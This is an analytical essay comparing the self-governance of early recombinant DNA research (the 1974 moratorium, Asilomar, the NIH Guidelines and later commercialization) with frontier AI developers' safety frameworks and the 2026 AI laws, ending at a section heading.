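# What the commercialization of biotechnology suggests about self-governance by frontier AI developers

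## From the 1974 research pause to company products, and how AI developers govern themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. The technique dates from the early 1970s and gave rise to the modern biotechnology industry. Some of its inventors were among the first to raise concerns about it publicly. In July 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments. This voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with graded safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major public funder of the work, then turned those precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded. By 1986 companies were selling genetically engineered drugs, and federal agencies were reviewing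 new products under ordinary safety law.

In artificial intelligence, by contrast, competing companies have built most of the leading systems, and they write many of their own safety rules. This is self-governance, in which the people or firms doing the work set rules and apply them to themselves without being legally required to. People still disagree about whether it can work for AI, and those on several sides cite the biologists' pause.

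### What the biologists made, and what they feared

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), written by an NIH official, describes how biologists use plasmids to add foreign DNA to bacteria. They cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, treat DNA from another cell in the same way, and mix the two. Some plasmids close up with a piece of the foreign DNA in the loop. The biologists put such a plasmid back into a bacterium, and each time the cell divides, both daughter cells get a copy. The foreign DNA can come from a fly, a frog or a human being. The cell remains a bacterium, since it usually gains one gene or less on top of thousands of its own. But if it also makes the protein that the new gene encodes, a vat of such bacteria can produce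 human insulin, for example.

Much of the fear centred on the bacterium that laboratories mostly used, *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), written by a former NIH director, reports that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to putting such material into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg asked other scientists for their views, and that autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

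A newly isolated enzyme soon made joining DNA much easier. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described splicing together two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In their letter, which *Science* printed that September, they warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee to study the problem.

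The Academy gave the job to Berg. On 26 July 1974 *Science* published the committee's answer, the "Berg letter", with eleven signatures that included those of Boyer and James Watson. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- building new plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacteria that lacked them
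- linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid

The scientists who called for the 1974 pause conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting in early 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The field depended largely on public grants at the time.

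### Asilomar and the meaning of containment

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last morning, the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner put a statement to the participants to see whether they agreed: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." According to Fredrickson, the chair recorded an overwhelming consensus for it, and only four or five people opposed the conference statement as a whole.

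The safeguards relied on containment, which means keeping an altered organism inside the laboratory and making it unlikely to survive if it gets out. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. DNA from warm-blooded animals seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people, so scientists were to copy it only in a moderate-risk laboratory and in weakened bacteria. A low-risk laboratory was usually enough for DNA from cold-blooded animals. A few experiments remained off limits, including copying toxin genes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. Berg and the other organizers admitted that their estimates were partly guesswork, and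 they wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved.

The NIH had already created its advisory committee, later called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), in October 1974. The committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own Guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as it acknowledged in a Federal Register notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

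The Guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, which Talbot describes as follows.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | More practices and equipment, above all safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | An inward flow of air through the entire laboratory, as though it were a giant hood |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets for all experiments, with scientists working through glove ports, behind further barriers |

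Biological containment applied to the organism rather than the laboratory. Its lowest level, EK1, meant using *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2 and EK3, biologists weakened the strain further. They could make it depend on nutrients it could get only in the laboratory, or make it sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids of the gut, and they had to show the RAC data on how poorly it survived. The Guidelines paired a physical level with a biological one for each kind of experiment. Researchers could use a weaker bacterium to make up for less physical containment, which mattered a lot to those who had no access to a P4 laboratory.

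### Why the Guidelines bound universities but not companies

Institutions that took NIH funds had to follow the Guidelines and run a biosafety committee, an internal body that reviewed the research. Other federal funders, such as the National Science Foundation, soon imposed the same terms. No statute backed these requirements. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* explains that the heaviest penalty was withdrawal of the funds. That penalty did not affect companies that paid for their own research.

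Politicians noticed the gap at once. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to secure compliance in every part of the research community, and in 1977 an interagency committee recommended a law to cover private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, with proposals ranging from licences for laboratories to a total moratorium pending a risk assessment. Two major bills, S. 1217 and H.R. 11192, got through committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate before that Congress ended in 1978, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress. A narrower bill in 1980, which also failed to become law, would only have required companies and other researchers outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work.

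Some local governments acted on their own. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, studied the matter. None of them knew the subject beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also gave the Guidelines legal force, so a company's legal obligations depended partly on where it was located.

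Elsewhere industry's compliance was voluntary. In January 1980 the NIH added a section to the Guidelines that let companies register experiments and have the NIH check the membership of their biosafety committees, with protection for trade secrets. Talbot reports that 51 companies had registered committees by 1983. Companies also submitted plans to exceed the 10-litre limit, some of them for large-scale production of insulin and growth hormone, and the NIH approved them after RAC review. Johnson wrote in 1982 that most of the industry had decided to comply. But companies could stop at any time, and by the mid-1980s several had bypassed the RAC and taken their research proposals straight to the agencies that would judge their products.

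### Patents, looser rules and the 1986 framework

The industry grew during the same period. Boyer, a signatory of the Berg letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and within a few years researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. On 16 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living organism made in the laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Eli Lilly's bacterial insulin only four years after scientists first produced it.

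Over the same years the NIH repeatedly loosened the Guidelines. Experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 had reached a consensus that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous germ. In December 1978 the NIH lowered most containment levels and exempted the experiments it considered safest. It also enlarged the RAC and required at least six of the 25 voting members to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Two revisions in 1980 lowered containment further. In July 1981 the NIH exempted work with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies. A version published in April 1982 eased the remaining requirements but kept the Guidelines mandatory for NIH-funded institutions. By then, millions of recombinant clones had caused no demonstrated harm. Historians disagree about how much of the loosening came from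 that evidence and how much from commercial pressure.

The Guidelines could not settle who should oversee products, especially organisms that companies meant to release outdoors. In 1983 a public interest group sued the NIH for approving a field test of bacteria designed to reduce frost damage on plants, and a federal judge blocked the test. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also claimed authority over the bacteria. A White House working group began addressing the problem in the spring of 1984, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the resulting *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* on 26 June 1986.

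The framework was a statement of policy, and it created no new law. The working group had concluded that existing statutes would mostly be adequate, that they offered quicker protection than new legislation, and that engineered products were too varied for a single act. It also wanted to avoid "impeding the growth of an infant industry". Jurisdiction followed the use of the product, as it did for conventional goods:

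- The FDA took drugs, medical devices and most foods.
- The Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plants, animal vaccines, and microbes that might harm crops or livestock.
- The EPA took microbial pesticides and many other engineered microbes.

When agencies' responsibilities overlapped, one was to lead. For products subject to review, a developer had to satisfy the agency that the product was safe before selling it, regardless of who had funded the research. This requirement extended oversight to companies nationwide. The NIH Guidelines remained in place for research and were still tied to NIH funding.

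### The rules AI developers wrote for themselves

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks in many fields. A developer's main safety document is its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards apply as its models become more capable.

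Most of these frameworks share an if-then structure. The developer names the dangers it takes most seriously, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control. For each danger, it describes a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold or comes close, the developer is supposed to tighten security against theft of the model, filter what users can obtain from it, or delay its release. In many frameworks, the developer also specifies who inside the company makes the decision.

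The approach resembles the Asilomar statement's, partly by design. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels of US laboratories, which are closely related to P1 to P4. But each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it, whereas the NIH, a public agency, wrote its Guidelines with the help of an advisory committee and public comment, and other institutions had to follow them.

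Governments encouraged this self-governance through two rounds of voluntary commitments, neither of which carried a legal penalty. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market. Eight more companies joined that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy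 a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California has since turned part of this practice into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law sets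 the threshold for a catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

The California law lets companies decide most of what their frameworks contain. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a bargain in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to check the developers' claims. A developer that departs from its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, so the framework is enforceable even though the state did not choose its thresholds.

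New York followed with its RAISE Act, which legislators amended in March 2026 to resemble California's law more closely. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November. *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois goes further than New York in requiring an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and that starts to apply in 2027. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) found no such requirement elsewhere in the United States.

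Congress has passed no equivalent, and the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies a month later, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

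### The question

Biotechnology began with publicly funded scientists and passed to companies within about twelve years. The federal government settled how it would review products only towards the end of that period. In frontier AI, companies were already doing most of the development before governments wrote any rules for it. Given this difference, what does biotechnology's history suggest about frontier AI?

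One reading is that the moratorium and Asilomar are a model to follow, because experts saw a danger early, stopped, and resumed only with precautions that fitted the risk. A less hopeful reading is that commercial interests ended the scientists' control once there was money to be made. The most sceptical reading is that self-governance served the scientists from the beginning, by keeping decisions in their hands and outside regulators away.

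## The view that the scientists' restraint is a model for AI

The hopeful reading starts with Berg's point, made looking back in *Nature* in 2008, that the call for a halt came from scientists, not from politicians, religious groups or journalists. The scientists made it before the work had hurt anyone, and within about seven months they had agreed on precautions for resuming it. Robert Pollack, who had telephoned Berg with his objection in 1971, takes a similar view. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, credit the debate that followed his objection with preparing the way for biosecurity measures that let researchers use the technology safely.

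*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the history of the first NIH Guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves, and that they had done so successfully for four decades. The paper was written after several failures in American biosafety, including incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, had suggested otherwise. Calling this history self-regulation stretches the term, since a public agency issued the Guidelines and could withdraw money from those who ignored them. The moratorium is a better example of self-governance because there was no penalty for breaking it.

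### What the pause covered

The Berg letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to hold off on only two types of genetic engineering experiment, one with resistance or toxin genes and one with animal viruses. Scientists could still build a plasmid with several resistance genes if the same combination already existed in nature. They could also join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids. The letter asked only that they think carefully beforehand, because many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses.

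The softer wording was partly tactical. David Baltimore, a member of Berg's committee, said that the argument against the animal experiments was vaguer and more convoluted, and that pressing it hard would have made the whole statement more difficult to accept. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes him in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with AI risk.

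The letter asked scientists to wait, with no set end date, until attempts had been made to evaluate the hazards and some of the open questions had been resolved. Berg's committee announced the request at a press conference on 18 July 1974, and the participants at Asilomar declared the pause over on 27 February 1975, a little more than seven months later. Some researchers then had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories. James Watson, who had signed the letter and soon turned against it, recalled waiting about two years to do the experiments he wanted.

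### The evidence that scientists obeyed

Berg wrote in 2008 that the moratorium was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". Vermeer (2024) repeats that statement in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND. Grace and the National Library of Medicine also describe observance as universal. But these are not independent confirmations. Grace's references for the point are two articles by Berg, one of them written with Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organizer. Nobody enforced the pause, so there are no inspection records to check the claim against.

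Other evidence makes Berg's account plausible. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, responded to the letter with a 16-page memorandum and sent hundreds of copies to colleagues around the world. According to Fredrickson, Curtiss pledged to stop experiments of the first type that were already under way. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of the scientists requesting plasmids before the letter appeared had been planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, so there was also planned work for the pause to stop.

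But molecular biologists did not always keep such promises. In the early 1970s the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis worried about hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted from him. The NIH agreed that outside researchers should sign a memorandum on precautions before receiving the viruses, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them failed to honour it. Breaking the moratorium would probably have been harder to hide and less rewarding. Academic scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing a full account of it, which would have revealed the breach, whereas a company can profit from work it never publishes.

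### Why the pause held

Grace interviewed Berg, Baltimore and the Harvard geneticist George Church, and concluded that scientists observed the moratorium mainly because of informal social pressure. The organizers had not been sure such pressure would work. Baltimore had wondered whether such a small group could bring about a moratorium, since nobody had tried it before.

A comparison of six historical attempts at self-governance ranked the biologists' effort as one of the two most successful, alongside that of Leo Szilard and other physicists in 1939 around the development of the atomic bomb. Its conclusions were tentative, but it identified five conditions that seem to make self-governance more likely. The biologists met all of them to some degree.

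| Condition | How it applied to the biologists |
|---|---|
| A salient risk | They could describe specific dangers, such as gut bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes, that existing equipment might create |
| A threat of clumsy government regulation | Sydney Brenner warned at Asilomar that doing nothing would invite interference and perhaps legislation |
| A small field | A single conference of about 150 people could bring together many of the leading laboratories |
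| Support from gatekeepers | *Science* printed the letter, the National Academy of Sciences backed it, and the NIH director promised prompt action |
| Support from eminent scientists | Watson already had a Nobel Prize, and three other signatories (Baltimore, Daniel Nathans and Berg) later won one |

These conditions did not all matter at the same time. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin told participants that they could be liable if their experiments harmed anyone. Berg thought that the legal session changed the outcome of the meeting. The risk of liability may explain why scientists accepted restrictions in February 1975, but it cannot explain why they had stopped work the previous July. Funding cannot explain the pause either. Baltimore estimated that the NIH then supplied more than 90 per cent of research money, which gave the later Guidelines their force,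 but the pause held before the NIH had attached any conditions to its grants. A small field, respected leaders and a danger that people could picture better explain the pause.

The participants and their admirers also disagree about what made Asilomar work. Baskin and colleagues praise the scientists' openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. Berg also valued having journalists there, but he and Baltimore told Grace that success had depended on keeping the agenda narrow. The organizers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes because they did not think scientists could settle those questions. Berg contrasted this with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, which were fruitless because of religious and ethical disputes. Baskin and colleagues add that nobody has since matched the openness they admire, which suggests it may be hard to copy.

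Pollack gave a less flattering reason for his own part. He knew the technology well but did not need it for his research, which made it easier for him to worry about it. "A shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work," he said, and he suspected he would have found excuses if he had been using the technology himself. Berg noticed something similar at Asilomar, where scientists tended to regard their own experiments as safe and other people's as needing rules.

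### How writers on AI use the case

Grace asked whether early work on AI risk had any precedent for success. She found that the biologists had also faced a fairly new danger that was hard to assess and offered few chances to learn from mistakes. But many of the most respected biologists were worried, whereas in 2015 AI researchers seldom led efforts to reduce AI risk. The biologists' experiments could also be done immediately, while most work on AI risk concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. Both differences have since narrowed. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that AI and genetic engineering had both drawn warnings from their own researchers and developers, and AI companies now test their current models for dangerous abilities.

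Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He thinks genetic engineering may be the best guide if dangerous AI becomes easy for many people to develop, because governments would struggle to control it through hardware. He attributes the success of the 1974 pause to a relatively small community that agreed the risks were real and kept to technical questions of safety. Scientists later called for a similar halt to editing the inherited DNA of human embryos. That debate involved more people and harder ethical questions, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about the work but did not stop it.

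Vermeer therefore expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless people first agree on the risks, and he notes that many signatories of a 2023 call for one ignored it themselves. One weakness in his comparison is that he lists private-sector leadership as a feature AI shares with genetic engineering. The private sector leads genetic engineering today, but university scientists were leading it in 1974.

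In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) responds to the common argument against restraint that a country that slows down will lose to its rivals. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safeguards to get ahead. This strengthens the case for caution but not for self-governance, because Abiri wants stronger government regulation.

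### Obedience, safety and public trust

People who call the pause a success may mean that scientists obeyed it, that it prevented harm, or that it earned the public's trust. The evidence that scientists obeyed it is reasonably good, although much of it comes from Berg. The evidence for the other two claims is weaker.

Grace concludes that the dangers of the experiments were close to non-existent, but notes that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. Berg told her that the members of his committee had thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that none of them could put the risk at zero. A pause can be sensible when a risk seems small but can't be ruled out. But because there was probably little harm to prevent, nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against a real threat.

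Grace thinks the scientists' precautions would have helped somewhat, but she notes that one was flawed. Biologists had disabled some strains of *E. coli* so that they would starve outside the laboratory, but Church and others later found that these strains could survive on nutrients from wild *E. coli* that had broken open. Grace is also unsure that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their research if the danger had looked worse but remained unproven, given how much they wanted to continue and to avoid outside regulation.

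The clearest practical benefit was better laboratory safety in general. The new technique had attracted biochemists with little training in handling microbes, some of whom pipetted cultures by mouth and poured them down the sink. The Guidelines made them learn safer methods. But one serious misuse of the technology was outside the conference's scope. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer germs.

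Berg believes that scientists won trust by drawing attention to the risks of their own work. MIRI, summarizing Grace's findings, is more guarded and considers it plausible that the Asilomar conference headed off regulation and improved the scientists' standing with the public. Yet Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during much of the controversy, describes "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" after Asilomar, with angry hearings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research in court. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, an article by critics of the scientists, observed during those years that the research was no longer a matter for "self regulation", since many towns had joined the debate. Some of the scientists were bitter too, and one official recalled Singer saying that she would not touch another public policy issue for 100 years.

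Berg himself has given a different explanation for why Congress lost interest in banning the research. He said Genentech's founding and first sale of shares "obliterated the concerns", because politicians could now see an industry they might damage. If he is right, candour may have given scientists the first say over the rules, but politicians' reluctance to damage the industry protected them from legislation.

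### Whether the pause was cheap

The main objection to using the moratorium as a model is that the biologists sacrificed little. They stopped two kinds of experiment for seven months, and so did their competitors. Public money paid for most of their research, and they had no genetically engineered products to sell. Stanford even applied for a patent on the gene-splicing method during the pause. An AI company that stops developing a model could lose customers and investors and fall behind rivals that carry on. On this view, the biologists' compliance is poor evidence of what such a company would do.

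Defenders reply that the scientists who held back made real sacrifices. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, had already abandoned a promising thesis project because of the possible danger. Curtiss gave up work in progress. The field was also fiercely competitive. When Lewis hesitated to share his hybrid viruses, Watson threatened to complain to *Science* and to Congress. Defenders can add that most companies later followed the NIH Guidelines although they were not required to, so restraint did not depend entirely on public funding.

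The scientists made sacrifices, but the moratorium never required anyone to lose revenue while competitors kept working. Their restraint therefore does not show that a company would accept such a loss.

Defenders can also argue that the lesson is to agree on restraint early, while there is little money to lose. Berg takes this view, advising publicly funded scientists to work out rules with the public as early as possible and warning that once corporate scientists begin to dominate a field "it will simply be too late". In frontier AI, companies already dominated the research before any of them published a safety framework. Berg's advice therefore counts against using his own moratorium as a model for those companies.

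## The view that commercial interests ended scientists' control

Berg's warning implies that money changes how a scientific field governs itself. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, argues that this happened in genetic engineering. Between 1978 and 1982 the NIH removed most of the controls that had followed Asilomar, and its officials said the early fears had been exaggerated. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright attributes the removal to "the exertion of social interests", not to scientists resolving the technical problems. By this she means the interests of governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and parts of the public.

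The disagreement over why the NIH eased its rules matters for AI. The Asilomar organizers had intended the rules to ease as knowledge improved, and that is what happened if the NIH was responding to evidence. But if it was responding to commercial interests, AI developers may likewise keep their safety rules only while those rules cost them little money.

### How money could have weakened the rules

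In 1976 a strict containment rule mostly slowed and inconvenienced university biologists, but a few years later it could make a company lose a product. The Supreme Court's 1980 ruling that inventors could patent engineered organisms made being first more valuable, and Stanford was already seeking a patent on the basic gene-splicing method. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, reports that two European groups gained about a year's lead while the NIH prohibited copying the hepatitis B virus, and that some American drug companies had to wait while they built better containment facilities. But the Office called the information on competitive harm "scanty", so this part of the argument rests on a few cases.

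Scientists' own finances were changing too. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, writes that companies took an unusually early interest in the technique and paid for university research, which created many new alliances. In 1980 Harvard considered becoming a minority shareholder in a new biotechnology company. The Congressional Research Service (1981) reports that the idea drew extensive criticism from the faculty, the press and other universities, and that Harvard's president, Derek Bok, dropped it that November. It adds that such ties were not new, since universities had worked closely with the electrical and chemical industries early in the twentieth century.

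Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy and served on the RAC as a lay member, explains how such ties could matter without anyone being corrupt. He writes in *Science on Trial* that most scientists do not believe conflict-of-interest concerns apply to them. They see conflict-of-interest rules as a legal device for keeping government officials honest, and believe they themselves answer only to the norms of truth and objectivity. A biologist with shares in a company might therefore vote to relax a rule and sincerely believe that the shares had not influenced the vote. But Krimsky is writing about scientists in general, and his account does not show that financial interests decided any particular vote.

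Governments also wanted the new industry, and a country with strict rules risked losing investment to one with looser rules. Britain published a policy paper on biotechnology in March 1981. In the United States, the officials who wrote the 1986 framework openly worried about holding back a young industry.

Companies had access to the people who made the rules. Wright's sources include a record of the NIH director's meeting with private companies on 2 June 1976, three weeks before the NIH issued the first Guidelines. They also include minutes of an October 1978 meeting between the NIH's parent department and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, two months before the first major relaxation of the Guidelines. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, confirms that officials met drug companies while revising the rules. The officials also met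 environmentalists and members of university biosafety committees.

An episode in May 1979 gives Wright's case more support. The RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the Guidelines compulsory for companies and other institutions that the NIH did not fund. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, kept compliance voluntary. Wright cites minutes of a meeting between Califano's general counsel and the drug manufacturers' association on 25 May, two days after the RAC's meeting ended. The timing does not prove that the companies persuaded Califano, who may have doubted he had the legal power to bind them. But the decision cannot have rested on safety data, because an experiment is no safer in a company laboratory than in a university one.

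### What the NIH relaxed, and when

The first Guidelines came under pressure before there was much of an industry. Within six months of their release, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision, and the RAC began revising them in January 1977, when Genentech was less than a year old. The molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted enough experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Drug companies were also asking for changes by November 1976, so even then scientists were not the only people who wanted looser rules.

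The NIH had included no procedure for amending the Guidelines, and the first revision took two years. After that the changes came quickly.

| Revision | What the NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered most containment levels, exempted the experiments it considered safest, and let anyone propose further changes for the RAC to discuss in public |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for many experiments with K-12, and let many scientists who used the strain notify only their local biosafety committee |
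| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more host organisms, and stopped registering or reviewing any experiment for which the Guidelines already set a containment level |
| July 1981 | Exempted experiments with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified and loosened the remaining rules, but kept them compulsory for institutions it funded |

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, by early 1981 scientists could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97 per cent without federal registration or review. In November 1980 the NIH had abolished the document in which a university described a riskier experiment and certified that it complied with the rules. The Office concluded that this change essentially ended central monitoring.

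Good safety data are a stronger reason to relax containment than to stop collecting records, because an agency needs records to find out whether it has misjudged a risk. The Office saw the change as consistent with the traditional view that government should not interfere with basic science. Avoiding such interference is an interest of the kind Wright describes, although academic scientists had it at least as much as companies did.

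The K-12 exemption was the most important of these steps because most studies used the strain. A divided RAC first voted for an exemption in September 1979. Fredrickson refused to go that far, partly because an exemption would also have removed the limits on large-scale production. He let the work proceed at P1, the lowest level of physical containment, without national registration. The full exemption followed in July 1981, after representatives of local biosafety committees wrote to request it. Between the two decisions, the Supreme Court ruled on patents and Genentech went public, but scientists also gathered more safety data. The timing of the exemption therefore fits both explanations.

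### What the safety evidence could show

To cause an outbreak, an engineered microbe has to acquire a dangerous gene, then escape from the laboratory, establish itself outside, and make enough of something harmful to cause disease. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the overall probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, so it can never be higher than that of the least likely step. If scientists could show that one step was impossible, they would not need to know much about the others. Much of the research on K-12 concerned whether it could survive in the human gut and whether it could cause disease.

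#### The Falmouth meeting

In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology met at the Falmouth workshop and concluded that K-12 does not flourish in the human gut. Nobody had shown that the plasmids allowed by the Guidelines could spread from it to other gut bacteria. Researchers had also deliberately given K-12 genes known to make other bacteria dangerous, and it had remained harmless. This last finding was especially reassuring because it meant that an accident would have to do what biologists had failed to do on purpose.

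The participants reviewed what was known about one laboratory strain, so their conclusions did not automatically apply to other hosts. Later tests in human volunteers found that some weakened strains survived better than their designers had predicted, and RAC members who opposed the exemption took this as a reason to wait. Outsiders also had trouble checking the consensus at first, because the workshop's full proceedings did not appear until May 1978, after the NIH had published proposed new rules in September 1977.

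#### The polyoma experiment

NIH scientists designed a worst-case test with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. A few molecules of its DNA can produce a tumour when injected directly into an animal. The scientists put the DNA into *E. coli* and found that it then caused no tumours in test animals. They reasoned that if DNA from such an infective virus was harmless inside bacteria, DNA from other tumour viruses probably was too. The result addressed the fear that had led Berg to postpone the SV40 experiment in 1971.

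Most specialists accepted the conclusion, but some objected that polyoma might be unusual, and someone at one RAC meeting suggested repeating the test with several other viruses. Some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections when the scientists used them outside bacteria, and critics writing in *Nature* in December 1979 thought the results were a reason for more caution. The experiment may help justify the later exemption of K-12, but the main paper came out in 1979, so the NIH could not have cited the published result when it made its first big relaxation in December 1978.

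#### Introns

In 1977 biologists found that many genes in animals and other complex organisms are interrupted by stretches of DNA, now called introns, that do not code for protein. An animal cell copies the whole gene into RNA and then cuts the introns out. Bacteria generally cannot remove introns this way, so a bacterium that picks up a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make a working animal protein from it. This made "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists copied large numbers of unidentified DNA fragments, look much less dangerous. Talbot notes that the discovery came from recombinant DNA research itself.

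Introns offered no protection against genes from other bacteria, which usually lack them. They also offered none when the goal was to have the bacterium make the protein, as it was in industry. Companies hoping to sell insulin used genes without introns, either made chemically or copied from edited RNA. The discovery of introns was therefore more reassuring about academic shotgun experiments than about commercial production.

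#### The insulin calculation

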